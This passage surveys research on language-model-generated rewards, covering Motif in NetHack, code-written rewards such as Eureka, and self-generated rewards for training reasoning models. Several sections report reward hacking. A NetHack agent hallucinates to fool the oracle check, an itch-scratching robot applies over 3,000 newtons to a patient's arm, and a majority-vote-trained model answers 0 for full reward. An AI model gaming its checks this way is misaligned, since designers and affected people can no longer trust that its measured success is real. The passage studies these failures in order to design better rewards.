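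In Motif, the language model only compares short messages, such as "The door opens," that NetHack shows on 10% to 20% of screens. Klissarov and colleagues reasoned that judging is often easier than acting, and a language model made no progress when they had it play the game itself.

They first trained an ordinary agent on the game score for a billion steps and recorded games during training. They then drew 500,000 pairs of observations from these recordings. For each pair, they gave the observations' two messages to Llama 2, a language model from 2023, and asked it to summarise what it knew about NetHack, analyse the messages, and choose the better one or neither.

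They then trained a reward model that gives each message m a score r(m). Training adjusts the scores so that they predict Llama 2's choices through the formula

P(m₁ preferred to m₂) = e^r(m₁) / (e^r(m₁) + e^r(m₂)).

If two messages score 2 and 1, the formula predicts that Llama 2 chooses the first 73% of the time. When Llama 2 chose neither, training pulls the two scores together. Finally, the agent receives the bonus

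F = r(m)/N(m)³ if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise,

where N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode and ε is the median score.

The option to choose neither message keeps Llama 2's guesses out of the training data, and the threshold ε stops the agent from pursuing small differences in score that are mostly noise. But the threshold also removes the distinction between bad messages and dull ones. The reward model ranked messages about kicking the agent's own kitten near the bottom, yet with the threshold they earn zero, the same as any dull message.

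Dividing the bonus by the message's count keeps the agent from seeking the same message forever. Llama 2 favoured messages about armour and weapons, which is sensible in NetHack, but the agent's available actions didn't let it use either. Without the count, the agent got stuck in endless loops, seeking things it couldn't achieve. When the bonus is divided by the cube of the count, it falls from 1 the first time a message appears to 0.125 the second time and 0.037 the third. The total stays below 1.21 however often the message repeats. With a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the count, the total would reach 18.6 after a hundred appearances.

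### What the agents learned in NetHack

Agents trained only on Motif's bonus scored higher in the game than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both scored higher still. However, the bonus contained information about the score. The standard prompt included an instruction for Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs, and the recorded games came from an agent trained on the score. Agents still did well when the prompt left out these hints, but clearly worse than when it included them.

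The agents' behaviour helps to explain the result. The agent trained on the score hurried down into the dungeon, where the monsters were too strong for it. The agent trained on the bonus fought more, gained experience and lived longer. It killed its pet in 33% of games, though this varied widely between runs. The score agent, which earned points for killing its pet, did so in 99% of games.

Motif also rewards events that usually come before progress. For example, it rewards the agent for opening a door, before a novelty bonus would reward it for finding the room behind. Klissarov and colleagues compare this to a value function, which would also be the ideal potential for reward shaping. But Motif gives the agent the score itself rather than the change in score, so the task's optimal policy is not guaranteed to stay the same.

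In harder tasks, the agent received a task reward only for reaching a certain place. When that place was the third or fourth dungeon level, agents with RND or no bonus never succeeded, while agents with Motif made substantial progress. On the easier task of reaching the second level, agents with Motif learned faster, but those with RND did better in the end. The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level. With Motif's bonus added to the task reward, agents succeeded about 30% of the time. None of the comparison methods made meaningful progress, even one that gave a bonus of 1 for every message regardless of its content, so the gain came from the language model's judgements.

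### Misalignment by composition

Klissarov and colleagues watched the successful agents and found that they almost never left the first level. The agent survived for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed the mold and ate its corpse. A hallucinating NetHack character sees monsters as other creatures, so the agent approached a monster without attacking it and tried to stay alive until the monster happened to look like the oracle. The success check then detected an oracle next to the agent and gave the reward.

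An agent trained on the task reward alone didn't find this trick, and Motif's bonus alone led to sensible play. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because two rewards that separately lead to aligned behaviour lead to misaligned behaviour when an agent optimises them together.

The evidence for the part of this claim about the task reward is weak. An agent trained on that reward alone never succeeded, so we can't tell from its behaviour what optimising the reward would lead to. The fault was in the success check, which accepted a hallucinated oracle. OpenAI's boat race had the same kind of fault.

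The bonus did not outweigh the task reward either. With the weights used in these experiments, finding the oracle was worth 500 before discounting, and a new message with a score of 1 was worth 0.1. The bonus mattered because with it the agent learned to survive long enough to exploit the fault. The bonus may also have encouraged the agent to eat corpses, since two of the reward model's highest-ranked messages were offers to eat one.

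As in the boat race, a bonus that preserves the optimal policy would not have removed the trick, so the designer had to correct the success check. When Klissarov and colleagues required that the agent not be hallucinating, agents trained with Motif still found the oracle, though less often.

### A small change of wording

The trick also depended on the prompt. Klissarov and colleagues wrote a second version with nearly the same meaning. They called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement. An agent trained with the resulting bonus went down into the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. Wording can therefore matter, but two prompts are too few to show how often it does. On the score task, the same change made no significant difference, perhaps because there are many ways to raise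 the score.

Larger versions of Llama 2 gave better results, and on the oracle task the largest was far more consistent than the two smaller ones. If the agents trained on these models' judgements used the same trick, the largest model led to more consistent cheating.

Deliberate changes to the prompt mostly had the intended effect. Compared with a prompt that stated no preference, asking for gold raised the gold collected by 106%, asking for combat raised kills by 150%, and asking for descent raised levels descended by 17%. The combat prompt gave killing monsters as its example of fighting, but the reward model trained on it also ranked a message about attacking the agent's own dog higher.

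### Learning the judgements during play

Motif needs recorded games that are varied enough to judge. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues point out that collecting them required an agent trained on a frequent reward, which a designer with a sparse task lacks. Their system, ONI, learns the bonus and the policy together. While the agent plays, a language model on a separate machine labels some of the latest game messages as helpful or unhelpful. The agent doesn't wait for the labels, because the model can label at most about 0.04% of the observations.

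The simplest version of ONI stores the labels in a table and gives no reward for a message that has no label yet. Another version trains a classifier on the labels, which can also judge messages similar to those in the table. The classifier version matched Motif on every task except the oracle, where Motif's figure is hard to interpret because of the trick. When the researchers kept only 1% of the labels, the table version did much worse, while the classifier version did about as well as before.

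They also tested whether the language model's understanding was necessary. One alternative, which rewards messages that share vocabulary with a written goal, did well on the standard tasks. But when they gave it the goal of collecting gold without killing monsters, and then the opposite goal, it produced two nearly identical agents, while ONI produced different ones.

SENSEI, Sancaktar and colleagues' method, extends Motif to environments without messages. GPT-4 picks the more interesting image from each pair, and a reward model learns from these choices to score how interesting a situation is. Since SENSEI can't count images the way Motif counts messages, it adds a second bonus for disagreement among several predictive models. The weight of this bonus rises when the agent reaches a situation with a high interest score, so that the agent goes somewhere interesting and then tries new things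 there.

In a maze where the agent had to open a chest with a key, an agent trained without the second bonus fetched the key, went to the chest and lingered there, because standing at the chest with a key counted as interesting, while opening it ended the episode. The full method opened the chest far more often. In a simulation of a robot at a desk, it also interacted with most objects more than an RND agent did, though each method was run only three times.

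### Rewards written as code

A language model can also write the reward function. In Eureka, the best-known method of this kind, the model writes 16 candidate functions from a description of the task. The system trains a policy with each, then gives the model statistics on how the parts of the reward changed during training, and the model revises the code. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of tasks in 29 environments. But Eureka keeps the candidates with the best benchmark scores, so these scores can overstate how well the behaviour matches what the designer wanted.

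*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined this gap. In two simulated humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed wildly. A scripted robot that hopped backwards earned about as much, so the benchmark's reward was at fault too. In another task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people, both co-authors, rated the behaviour, but the force was measured and doesn't depend on their judgement.

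One remedy is to have a model watch the trained agent, as *RDA* (2026) does, whereas Eureka uses only numbers. On a humanoid benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored how well the agents' behaviour followed instructions, giving RDA 0.70 and Eureka 0.47. Such ratings may be unreliable when important parts of the task don't show on camera. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, human ratings of task completion correlated well with the benchmark on simple manipulation tasks (0.78) but poorly on patient-care tasks (0.36), where success depends on forces that aren't visible. The paper predicts that model judges will have the same difficulty.

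### How the written rewards fail

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults in generated reward code into three types. In reward flooding, small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One function for DoorKey gave 0.02 for every move forward, and the agent walked in circles, much like Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle, and succeeded about 5% of the time. In semantic misunderstanding, the code misrepresents the environment, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for actions. The third type, rewards too weak to guide the agent, was rare.

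Their remedy is a diagnostic loop. An agent trains with the generated reward for 500 episodes, and a program checks the results. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the program warns of reward hacking. If the success rate and the average reward are both below 0.1, it warns that the added reward is too weak. The language model receives the warning, the figures and its old code, and writes a new version, up to three times. A new agent then trains for 3,000 episodes. The table gives success rates at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

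| Map | No added reward | RND | Code, one attempt | Code, with the loop | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5x5 | 99.8% | 13.2% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8x8 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 10.4% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 52.3% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 6.1% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The loop helped most on maps with a clear series of steps, such as fetching a key and opening a door. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no added reward.

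The comparison with RND is of limited value because Wang and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1 throughout. At 0.01, RND solved the small DoorKey map in every run, though it still reached only 0.9% on the larger one. Training was also short. At the usual time limit, 3,000 episodes on the larger map last at most 1.9 million steps, while the agents of Villalobos-Arias and colleagues trained for about 20 million frames, and most of those without a bonus learned the task. Generated code therefore speeds up learning on this map but does not make an otherwise impossible task possible. Adding RND to the generated reward lowered success on the larger DoorKey map from 58.3% to 0.1%.

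It is also unclear how much the warnings contribute. When the language model received only the figures, success on KeyCorridor fell from 86.7% to 11.5%. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, without any diagnosis of the model's own code, raised it to 70.7%. In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave three language models the full description of the environment and the list of mistakes before their first attempt. The loop then produced no statistically reliable improvement in any of six comparisons. With this prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 99.5% on the larger DoorKey map at its first attempt. Much of the original gain therefore came from telling the model what to avoid.

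The warnings can even do harm. When the task is to make a simulated robot run, no point counts as success, so the success rate is always zero while the reward is high. The program therefore reported reward hacking every time, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

### Whether the assumptions are easier to see

Designers who write a prompt have to put some of their assumptions into words, which other people can read and change. Code is even more explicit. Anyone looking for the cause of the circling in DoorKey can find the line that adds 0.02 to the reward for a step, delete it and train again.

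But a prompt records only what the designer asked for. Motif worked without any hints in the prompt because it relied on Llama 2's own assumptions about good play, which are harder to inspect. Klissarov and colleagues found that Llama 2 tended to favour longer messages, although no prompt had requested this. In one of their examples, it favours a message about "a staircase up" because stairs suggest a way deeper into the dungeon, but in NetHack this message describes stairs that lead up. The designer can list the messages with the highest scores, as the researchers did, but their list did not reveal that one prompt would lead the agent to hallucination and a nearly identical prompt would lead it to the real oracle.

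Generated code is therefore the better choice when a designer wants to check assumptions, if a short program can express what matters. The program needs direct access to facts about the environment, such as the agent's position or what it carries, and it is hard to write for images or free text. Designers still have to test readable code by watching the trained agent, since the reward that led to the force on the patient's arm was also readable.

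Both approaches also depend on the language model's knowledge of the task. NetHack has been popular since 1987, and people have written a lot about it. But when Klissarov and colleagues asked an older language model, FLAN-T5, about the game, its output described NetHack as a first-person shooter. A reward model trained on FLAN-T5's preferences would still have scored every message.

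## Self-generated rewards in the training of language models

Developers often train language models on maths and programming problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. In Yang and colleagues' formal description, the state is the problem plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token. The state and action fully determine the next state, and the discount factor is usually 1. The reward typically comes only at the end, so a model writing a thousand-token answer takes about a thousand actions before it receives any reward.

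### Where the checker gives no signal

Many of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic and compares the answers to a problem with each other:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts produces at least one right answer in only 0.6% of groups of six.

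Training also makes a model's answers more alike. Suppose the model solves a problem by algebra in 60% of its attempts and with a drawing in 10%, always correctly, and fails in the other 30%. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. In a simple model of training with one adjustable score per method, the average push on a score is the method's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the mean. That is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for algebra and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for the drawing. Both methods earn the same reward, but the push towards algebra is six times as strong because the model uses it more often. This does no harm on the problem at hand, but a harder problem may need the drawing. Researchers look for such losses with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right (pass@1 is ordinary accuracy).

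Some researchers keep the checker that grades the model's answers and add a bonus for novelty or randomness. Others remove the checker and reward the model for its own confidence, or for agreement among its answers. Because a novelty bonus favours unlikely answers and a confidence reward favours likely ones, the two approaches fail in nearly opposite ways.

### Cheap novelty

Plain state counts are useless here because, as Pan and colleagues point out, even a small change to a sequence of tokens produces a different state, probably one never seen before. A model rewarded for new sequences could write "hence" instead of "so" and collect the bonus for the same solution. A policy-entropy bonus has a similar weakness, since choosing at random among "so", "hence" and "thus" adds 1.1 nats of entropy without adding a new idea.

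A coarser count can fail in the opposite direction. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried turning each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and sorting the embeddings into cells. Most answers landed in the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

They then used the model's own surprise. For an answer of T tokens, the bonus is

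F = −(1/T) Σ log π(token | text so far),

which is high when the model considered its own words unlikely. A model could earn this bonus by writing nonsense, so Dai and colleagues cap it at a fixed fraction of the size of the task reward. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and the cap is a fifth. The best possible wrong answer then scores −0.8 and still ranks below every right one.

However, this cap doesn't preserve the optimal policy. A model that collects the full bonus on every answer gains 0.2 per problem, as much as it would gain by answering correctly ten percentage points more often. So it could become slightly less accurate and still increase its total reward. Dai and colleagues also shrink the bonus during training, which removes that incentive if the bonus reaches zero.

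For training with a critic, they built a second bonus, the standard deviation of value estimates from several critics that share one network but have separate outputs. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 17,000 maths problems. The table gives percentage accuracy on four sets of test problems. PPO is a standard learning algorithm that uses a critic.

| Training | MATH | AMC23 | AIME24 | AIME25 | Average |
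|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 87.3 | 63.6 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 48.2 |
| GRPO with surprise bonus | 87.7 | 67.8 | 23.3 | 23.5 | 50.6 |
| PPO | 86.6 | 64.1 | 17.8 | 17.5 | 46.5 |
| PPO with four critics | 87.3 | 63.9 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 48.5 |

The gains are small. Each AIME contest has 30 problems, so 2.5 points is less than one problem, and the results table doesn't show the spread between training runs. The schedule for the bonus's weight mattered as much as the bonus itself. With a constant weight, the average was 48.2, the same as with no bonus. The best schedule kept the weight high early in training and then cut it abruptly.

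The surprise bonus also kept the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, which may matter more than the bonus's effect on accuracy. Under plain GRPO, the model started with this gap in confidence but lost it during training. Dai and colleagues explain that the surprise bonus lowers the relative reward of confident mistakes, while an entropy bonus at a given step is the same whichever token the model picks.

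They also prove that disagreement among critics matches a count-based bonus in linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Nobody has shown that text generation has this structure. The proof assumes that each critic is trained on a different random sample of the data, but in the four-critic run in the table, every critic was trained on all the data. Their disagreement must have come from something else, such as different starting weights. The bonus did fall during training and was higher on unfamiliar problems, as expected of a count-based bonus.

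### Distance from earlier solutions

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, measure novelty by comparing an answer's embedding z with the embeddings z′ of recent right answers to the same problem:

F = 1 − max cos(z, z′) if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong.

The cosine is 1 for embeddings that point the same way, so a close paraphrase earns almost nothing. Wrong answers earn nothing, however unusual they are. *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) also restricts its diversity bonus to correct answers, to keep training stable.

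ExTra adds the bonus after GRPO has computed the advantages, so when every answer in a group is right, novelty is the only signal. When every answer is wrong, there is still no signal, so ExTra has a second mechanism for hard problems. From the failed attempts, it picks the opening that the model wrote with the least uncertainty and has the model continue from there in a later batch. This resembles Go-Explore's return to a promising place, except that ExTra uses the model's confidence to choose the place. In a test on 600 such openings, confidence predicted success better than 20 other measures did, but the correlation was only 0.23.

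Hu, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B in groups of six answers for 250 steps. The table gives averages over six maths benchmarks, in percent.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1 | 66.4 |
| Restarts only | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| Novelty bonus only | 51.1 | 70.6 |
| Both, bonus weight 0.5 | 48.2 | 68.2 |
| Both, bonus weight 1 | 52.0 | 73.2 |
| Both, bonus weight 5 | 41.6 | 60.9 |

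Most of the gain in accuracy came from the bonus. On another model, Nemotron-1.5B, the full method raised pass@1 by only 1.0 point and pass@16 by 2.6 points. With a bonus weight of 5, the model did worse than with no bonus, even though only correct answers could receive the bonus.

Restricting the bonus to right answers doesn't preserve the optimal policy either. Suppose the checker gives 1 for a right answer and the bonus has a weight of 1. A model that always uses one familiar method and is always right earns 1. A model that varies its methods, is right 60% of the time and has an average novelty of 0.8 when right earns an average of 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08. ExTra's totals differ because it adds the bonus after normalising, but a heavy bonus may have caused a similar trade of accuracy for novelty there.

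The choice of measure mattered most for variety. When the researchers replaced embedding distance with a bonus for new four-word sequences, pass@1 fell by one point and pass@16 by five. They suggest that the new sequences were often just paraphrases. Embedding distance is harder to increase by paraphrasing, but it also reflects a designer's prior, since whoever trained the embedding model decided which texts count as similar.

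### A penalty for seeing the same thing twice

An agent that acts over many turns receives observations from its environment, and these are easier to count than the text it writes. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep a list of every observation in the current episode. If the next observation exactly matches one on the list, the agent loses a fortieth of the reward for success, but it gets no reward for new observations.

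A source of random text could help the agent avoid penalties, but it couldn't attract the agent as a noisy television would, because there is no positive bonus. The agent can't escape a penalty by rewording its actions, since only the environment's reply counts.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO in two text environments, ALFWorld, where the agent does household chores, and WebShop, where it shops online. The trained agent succeeded in 94.0% of ALFWorld episodes and 78.3% of WebShop episodes. The best earlier method had published figures of 90.6% and 67.1%, but these came from another group's training runs. A more informative test compared two PPO agents that differed only in the penalty, after 100 training steps. In rooms they had not seen in training, 61.8% of the plain agent's observations were repeats, compared with 36.6% for the penalised agent. The plain agent found the object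 it needed in 64.8% of episodes, and the penalised agent did so in 85.9%.

The penalty changed behaviour much less in WebShop than in ALFWorld. In WebShop, 40.8% of steps were repetitive, compared with 43.3% for an agent trained with the older method GiGPO. In ALFWorld, the shares were 11.5% and 45.3%. Exact matching suits ALFWorld, which builds its replies from fixed templates.

The designer assumes that an agent learns nothing from a repeated observation. But ALFWorld gives the same reply to every impossible action, so an agent is penalized for a second failed action even if it is a different action and the agent has just learned that it doesn't work. An episode can also last 50 steps, so the penalties can add up to 1.2 times the reward for success. If an agent can end the episode itself, it may get more reward by giving up than by continuing a search with many repeats. Agents learned something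 similar from the penalty in Malegaonkar and colleagues' invisible-path task. Dupty and colleagues add that larger models may get stuck in loops less often.

### What carries over from reward shaping

The potential rule applies to text generation without change, because writing an answer is an episode that ends. However, GRPO usually gives each answer a single total reward, and in that case a potential-based reward has no effect. Shaping with a final potential of zero changes all the totals in a group by the same amount, so subtracting the group mean removes the change, and the standard deviation stays the same. Methods that take back a bonus by the end of the episode would have the same problem, since the bonus and the later deduction cancel within each answer. They could affect learning only if the algorithm gave separate credit to parts of an answer, for instance through a critic.

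Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, nevertheless report a potential-based bonus that improves GRPO. Their method, DIVER, uses as its potential the diversity d of the text so far, meaning how much its wording or equations differ from the other answers in the group. They state a theorem that the bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and then add up the payments over an answer of T tokens:

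γᵀd(complete answer) − d(problem) = γᵀd(complete answer),

since the problem alone has a diversity of zero. The total depends on the answer, so the theorem's conclusion doesn't follow. This is the error that Grześ described for episodes that stop. With γ = 1, an answer with a diversity of 0.7 still earns 0.5 more, before weighting, than an answer with 0.2. Setting the final potential to zero would restore the guarantee and remove the bonus's entire effect.

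DIVER is therefore an ordinary diversity bonus for correct answers, and its results are evidence about that kind of bonus. It scored 3.2 points higher than GRPO on tests outside mathematics and 6.7 points higher in pass@32 on AIME25, a difference of two problems out of 30.

None of these studies tested PBIM, GRM or ADOPS on a language model. The guarantee for fading a bonus to zero transfers most easily. Once the bonus reaches zero, the checker's reward is the only objective. Dai and colleagues' results with different schedules are consistent with that guarantee.

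### Confidence in place of a checker

A checker needs reference answers or tests, which are expensive and may not exist for the hardest problems. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compares five rewards that need neither. In the table, π_t is the model's distribution over the next token at step t, U is the uniform distribution over tokens, and H is entropy. The last column describes how each reward failed when used to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

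| Reward | Formula | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ D_KL(U ‖ π_t) | Slow decline |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the group's most common one, else 0 | Slow decline |
| Low token entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(π_t) | Repetitive text |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σ log π(token) | Repetitive text |
| Probability | product of all π(token) | Very short answers |

The failures in the last two rows follow from the formulas. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.60 and a 100-token answer has 0.006, so the model gains reward by being brief. If the reward is an average over tokens instead, the model can raise it by adding text that it finds easy to predict, such as a repeat of a sentence it has just written.

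Average log-probability, used as a confidence reward, is the surprise bonus of Dai and colleagues with the sign reversed. Both rewards can raise accuracy because they correct different mistakes. The surprise bonus helps a model that has a checker but settles too early on one kind of answer, while the confidence reward helps a model whose most likely answers are usually right but that often picks less likely ones.

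A confidence reward is the only reward the model is trained on, so methods that preserve the optimal policies of a task reward do not apply. Whether training on it improves the model depends entirely on how well confidence tracks correctness.

### How a wrong majority wins

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes majority-vote training, in which the model writes several solutions to each problem, a program finds the most common final answer, and every solution with that answer earns a reward of 1. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, but the model gives 12 in 30% of its attempts, 15 in 45%, and various other answers in the rest. With enough attempts, 15 will be the most common answer, so the solutions that end in 15 will earn the reward.

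He and colleagues derive the effect of also penalising the model for moving away from its previous policy. If each round reached the best policy for its reward, it would multiply the odds of the winning answer by a fixed factor. The table uses a factor of 2.

| Rounds | Gives 15 (average reward) | Gives 12 (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 30% |
| 1 | 62% | 21% |
| 2 | 77% | 13% |
| 3 | 87% | 7% |
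| 5 | 96% | 2% |

The reward more than doubles while accuracy falls almost to zero, which is reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it. If 15 had been the right answer, the same arithmetic would have produced a nearly perfect model. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the general result that the probability of the most likely answer goes to 1, whether or not that answer is right. In their version, He and colleagues assume that the majority answer stays the same and that its share rises in every round. These conditions don't guarantee that the share approaches 1, since the increases could shrink so quickly that it levels off below 1, but in real training it often gets close.

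They tested this by training the model on each of 25 problems separately, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference. In the other three, the model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

### Early gains and later collapse

On a large set of problems, training without a checker often starts well. He et al. found that training with majority voting at first matched or beat training on the true answers in three maths contests. The vote reward then kept rising while accuracy fell. Tuning changed when accuracy fell but almost never prevented it, and even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

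*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a complete collapse. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. On a problem about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed on 0.

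Reviewing earlier work in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) conclude that self-generated rewards "tend to lead to reward hacking or diversity collapse" and generally can't beat rewards based on true correctness unless the model already covers the right answers well. Their own experiments don't test these conclusions, because they use a reward based on the probability the model gives to a reference answer, which somebody has to supply. He and colleagues' results are more direct evidence.

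How long a model can train on majority-vote rewards before they become inaccurate depends on the starting model. On the same problems, reward accuracy collapsed by step 40 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stayed above 80% throughout for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from worked solutions. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training with a checker. He et al. therefore propose short runs of majority-vote training as a low-compute way to choose a base model, even though the runs ruin the model being trained.

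Early gains are also weaker evidence than they seem that majority votes are a useful reward. He et al. selected 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong and trained the model on those votes, yet it still improved on two contests. They cite earlier work that attributes early gains partly to learning the expected answer format. Ding (2026) notes in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that even random rewards have helped some base models.

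### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer another explanation. Each training step sums the updates from many problems, and a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of how the model changes on that problem. If the updates from wrong votes point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, while those from right votes share a direction and add up.

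In five models, updates computed from votes and from true answers on the same responses pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, after correcting for sampling noise. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of them. Randomly reversing 30% of the marks based on the true answers preserved the update's direction, but reversing 30% by a single rule based on answer length destroyed it.

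Whether the wrong votes share a pattern therefore matters more than how many there are. Voting should fail when a misconception leads the model to get many problems wrong in the same way. Wilson and colleagues also found that training on true answers still gave better final results than training on voted answers, so the two are not equivalent despite the agreement they measured at each step.

### Why more problems can make it worse

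He et al. trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training was stable on sets of up to 128 problems but always led to reward hacking on sets of 512 or more. This is surprising if training on a problem only strengthens the majority answer to that problem.

Ding explains it by what the problems share. Suppose every problem has two possible answers, A and B, and the model writes three solutions to each. If it answers A with probability p, majority voting pushes it towards A on average by

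f(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Suppose p = 0.6 for half of the problems and p = 0.4 for the other half. The pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel, so anything that affects all problems alike, such as a general preference for A, does not change. If the probabilities then rise by chance to 0.62 and 0.42, the pushes become +0.057 and −0.039. These no longer cancel, and the general preference for A grows. This happens when p is between about 0.21 and 0.79. When the model is more certain than that, a small shared preference shrinks.

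Training is thus a race. Each problem moves towards certainty on its own, but with N problems it gets only 1/N of the training. The shared preference receives a push from all of them and grows at the same rate however many there are. Ding estimates the critical number of problems as

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[f_max/f(p₀)]),

where δ is the size of the initial chance preference, λ the strength with which the shared preference moves each answer, p₀ the initial probability of the likelier answer, and f_max the highest value of f, about 0.096. With δ = 0.01, p₀ = 0.62 and λ = 0.1, this gives about 900 problems. Doubling λ reduces it to about 220. Above that number, every problem ends with the same answer, as in the science example.

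Simulations of this model confirmed the formula's main predictions. In a small transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it made collapse return. Ding tried to predict from the starting network which runs would collapse, but the predictions were no more accurate than always predicting collapse, so developers can't yet use the formula to determine how many problems are safe. Wilson and colleagues found almost no shared error early in training, which is compatible with the theory because a shared error can start small and grow.

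### Attempts to prevent collapse

To stop a model from always giving the same answer, Ding tested an entropy bonus that rewarded variety across the answers to a whole batch of problems. In the small transformer, the bonus stopped the model from favouring one answer everywhere, but the model collapsed to another shared pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell. A model can earn the bonus by varying its answers without matching them to the right problems.

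*Co-rewarding* (2025) has the model answer two wordings of each question and uses the votes from one to reward the answers to the other. When three Qwen models were trained on the MATH problems, the accuracy of ordinary majority votes fell sharply, while that of votes across the two wordings stayed stable. The method catches errors that depend on the wording, but it would not catch a misconception that leads to the same wrong answer in both. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that rewards based on consensus remain tied to the model's own answers.

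Small training sets are a practical safeguard against collapse. He et al. trained a model by majority vote on the 40 problems of a single contest, and its accuracy rose and then held steady. They also had models check their own work on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. Qwen3-1.7B, an instruction-tuned model, improved from just above 60% to more than 80% without collapsing. Its base version improved with one wording of the checking prompt and failed with another.
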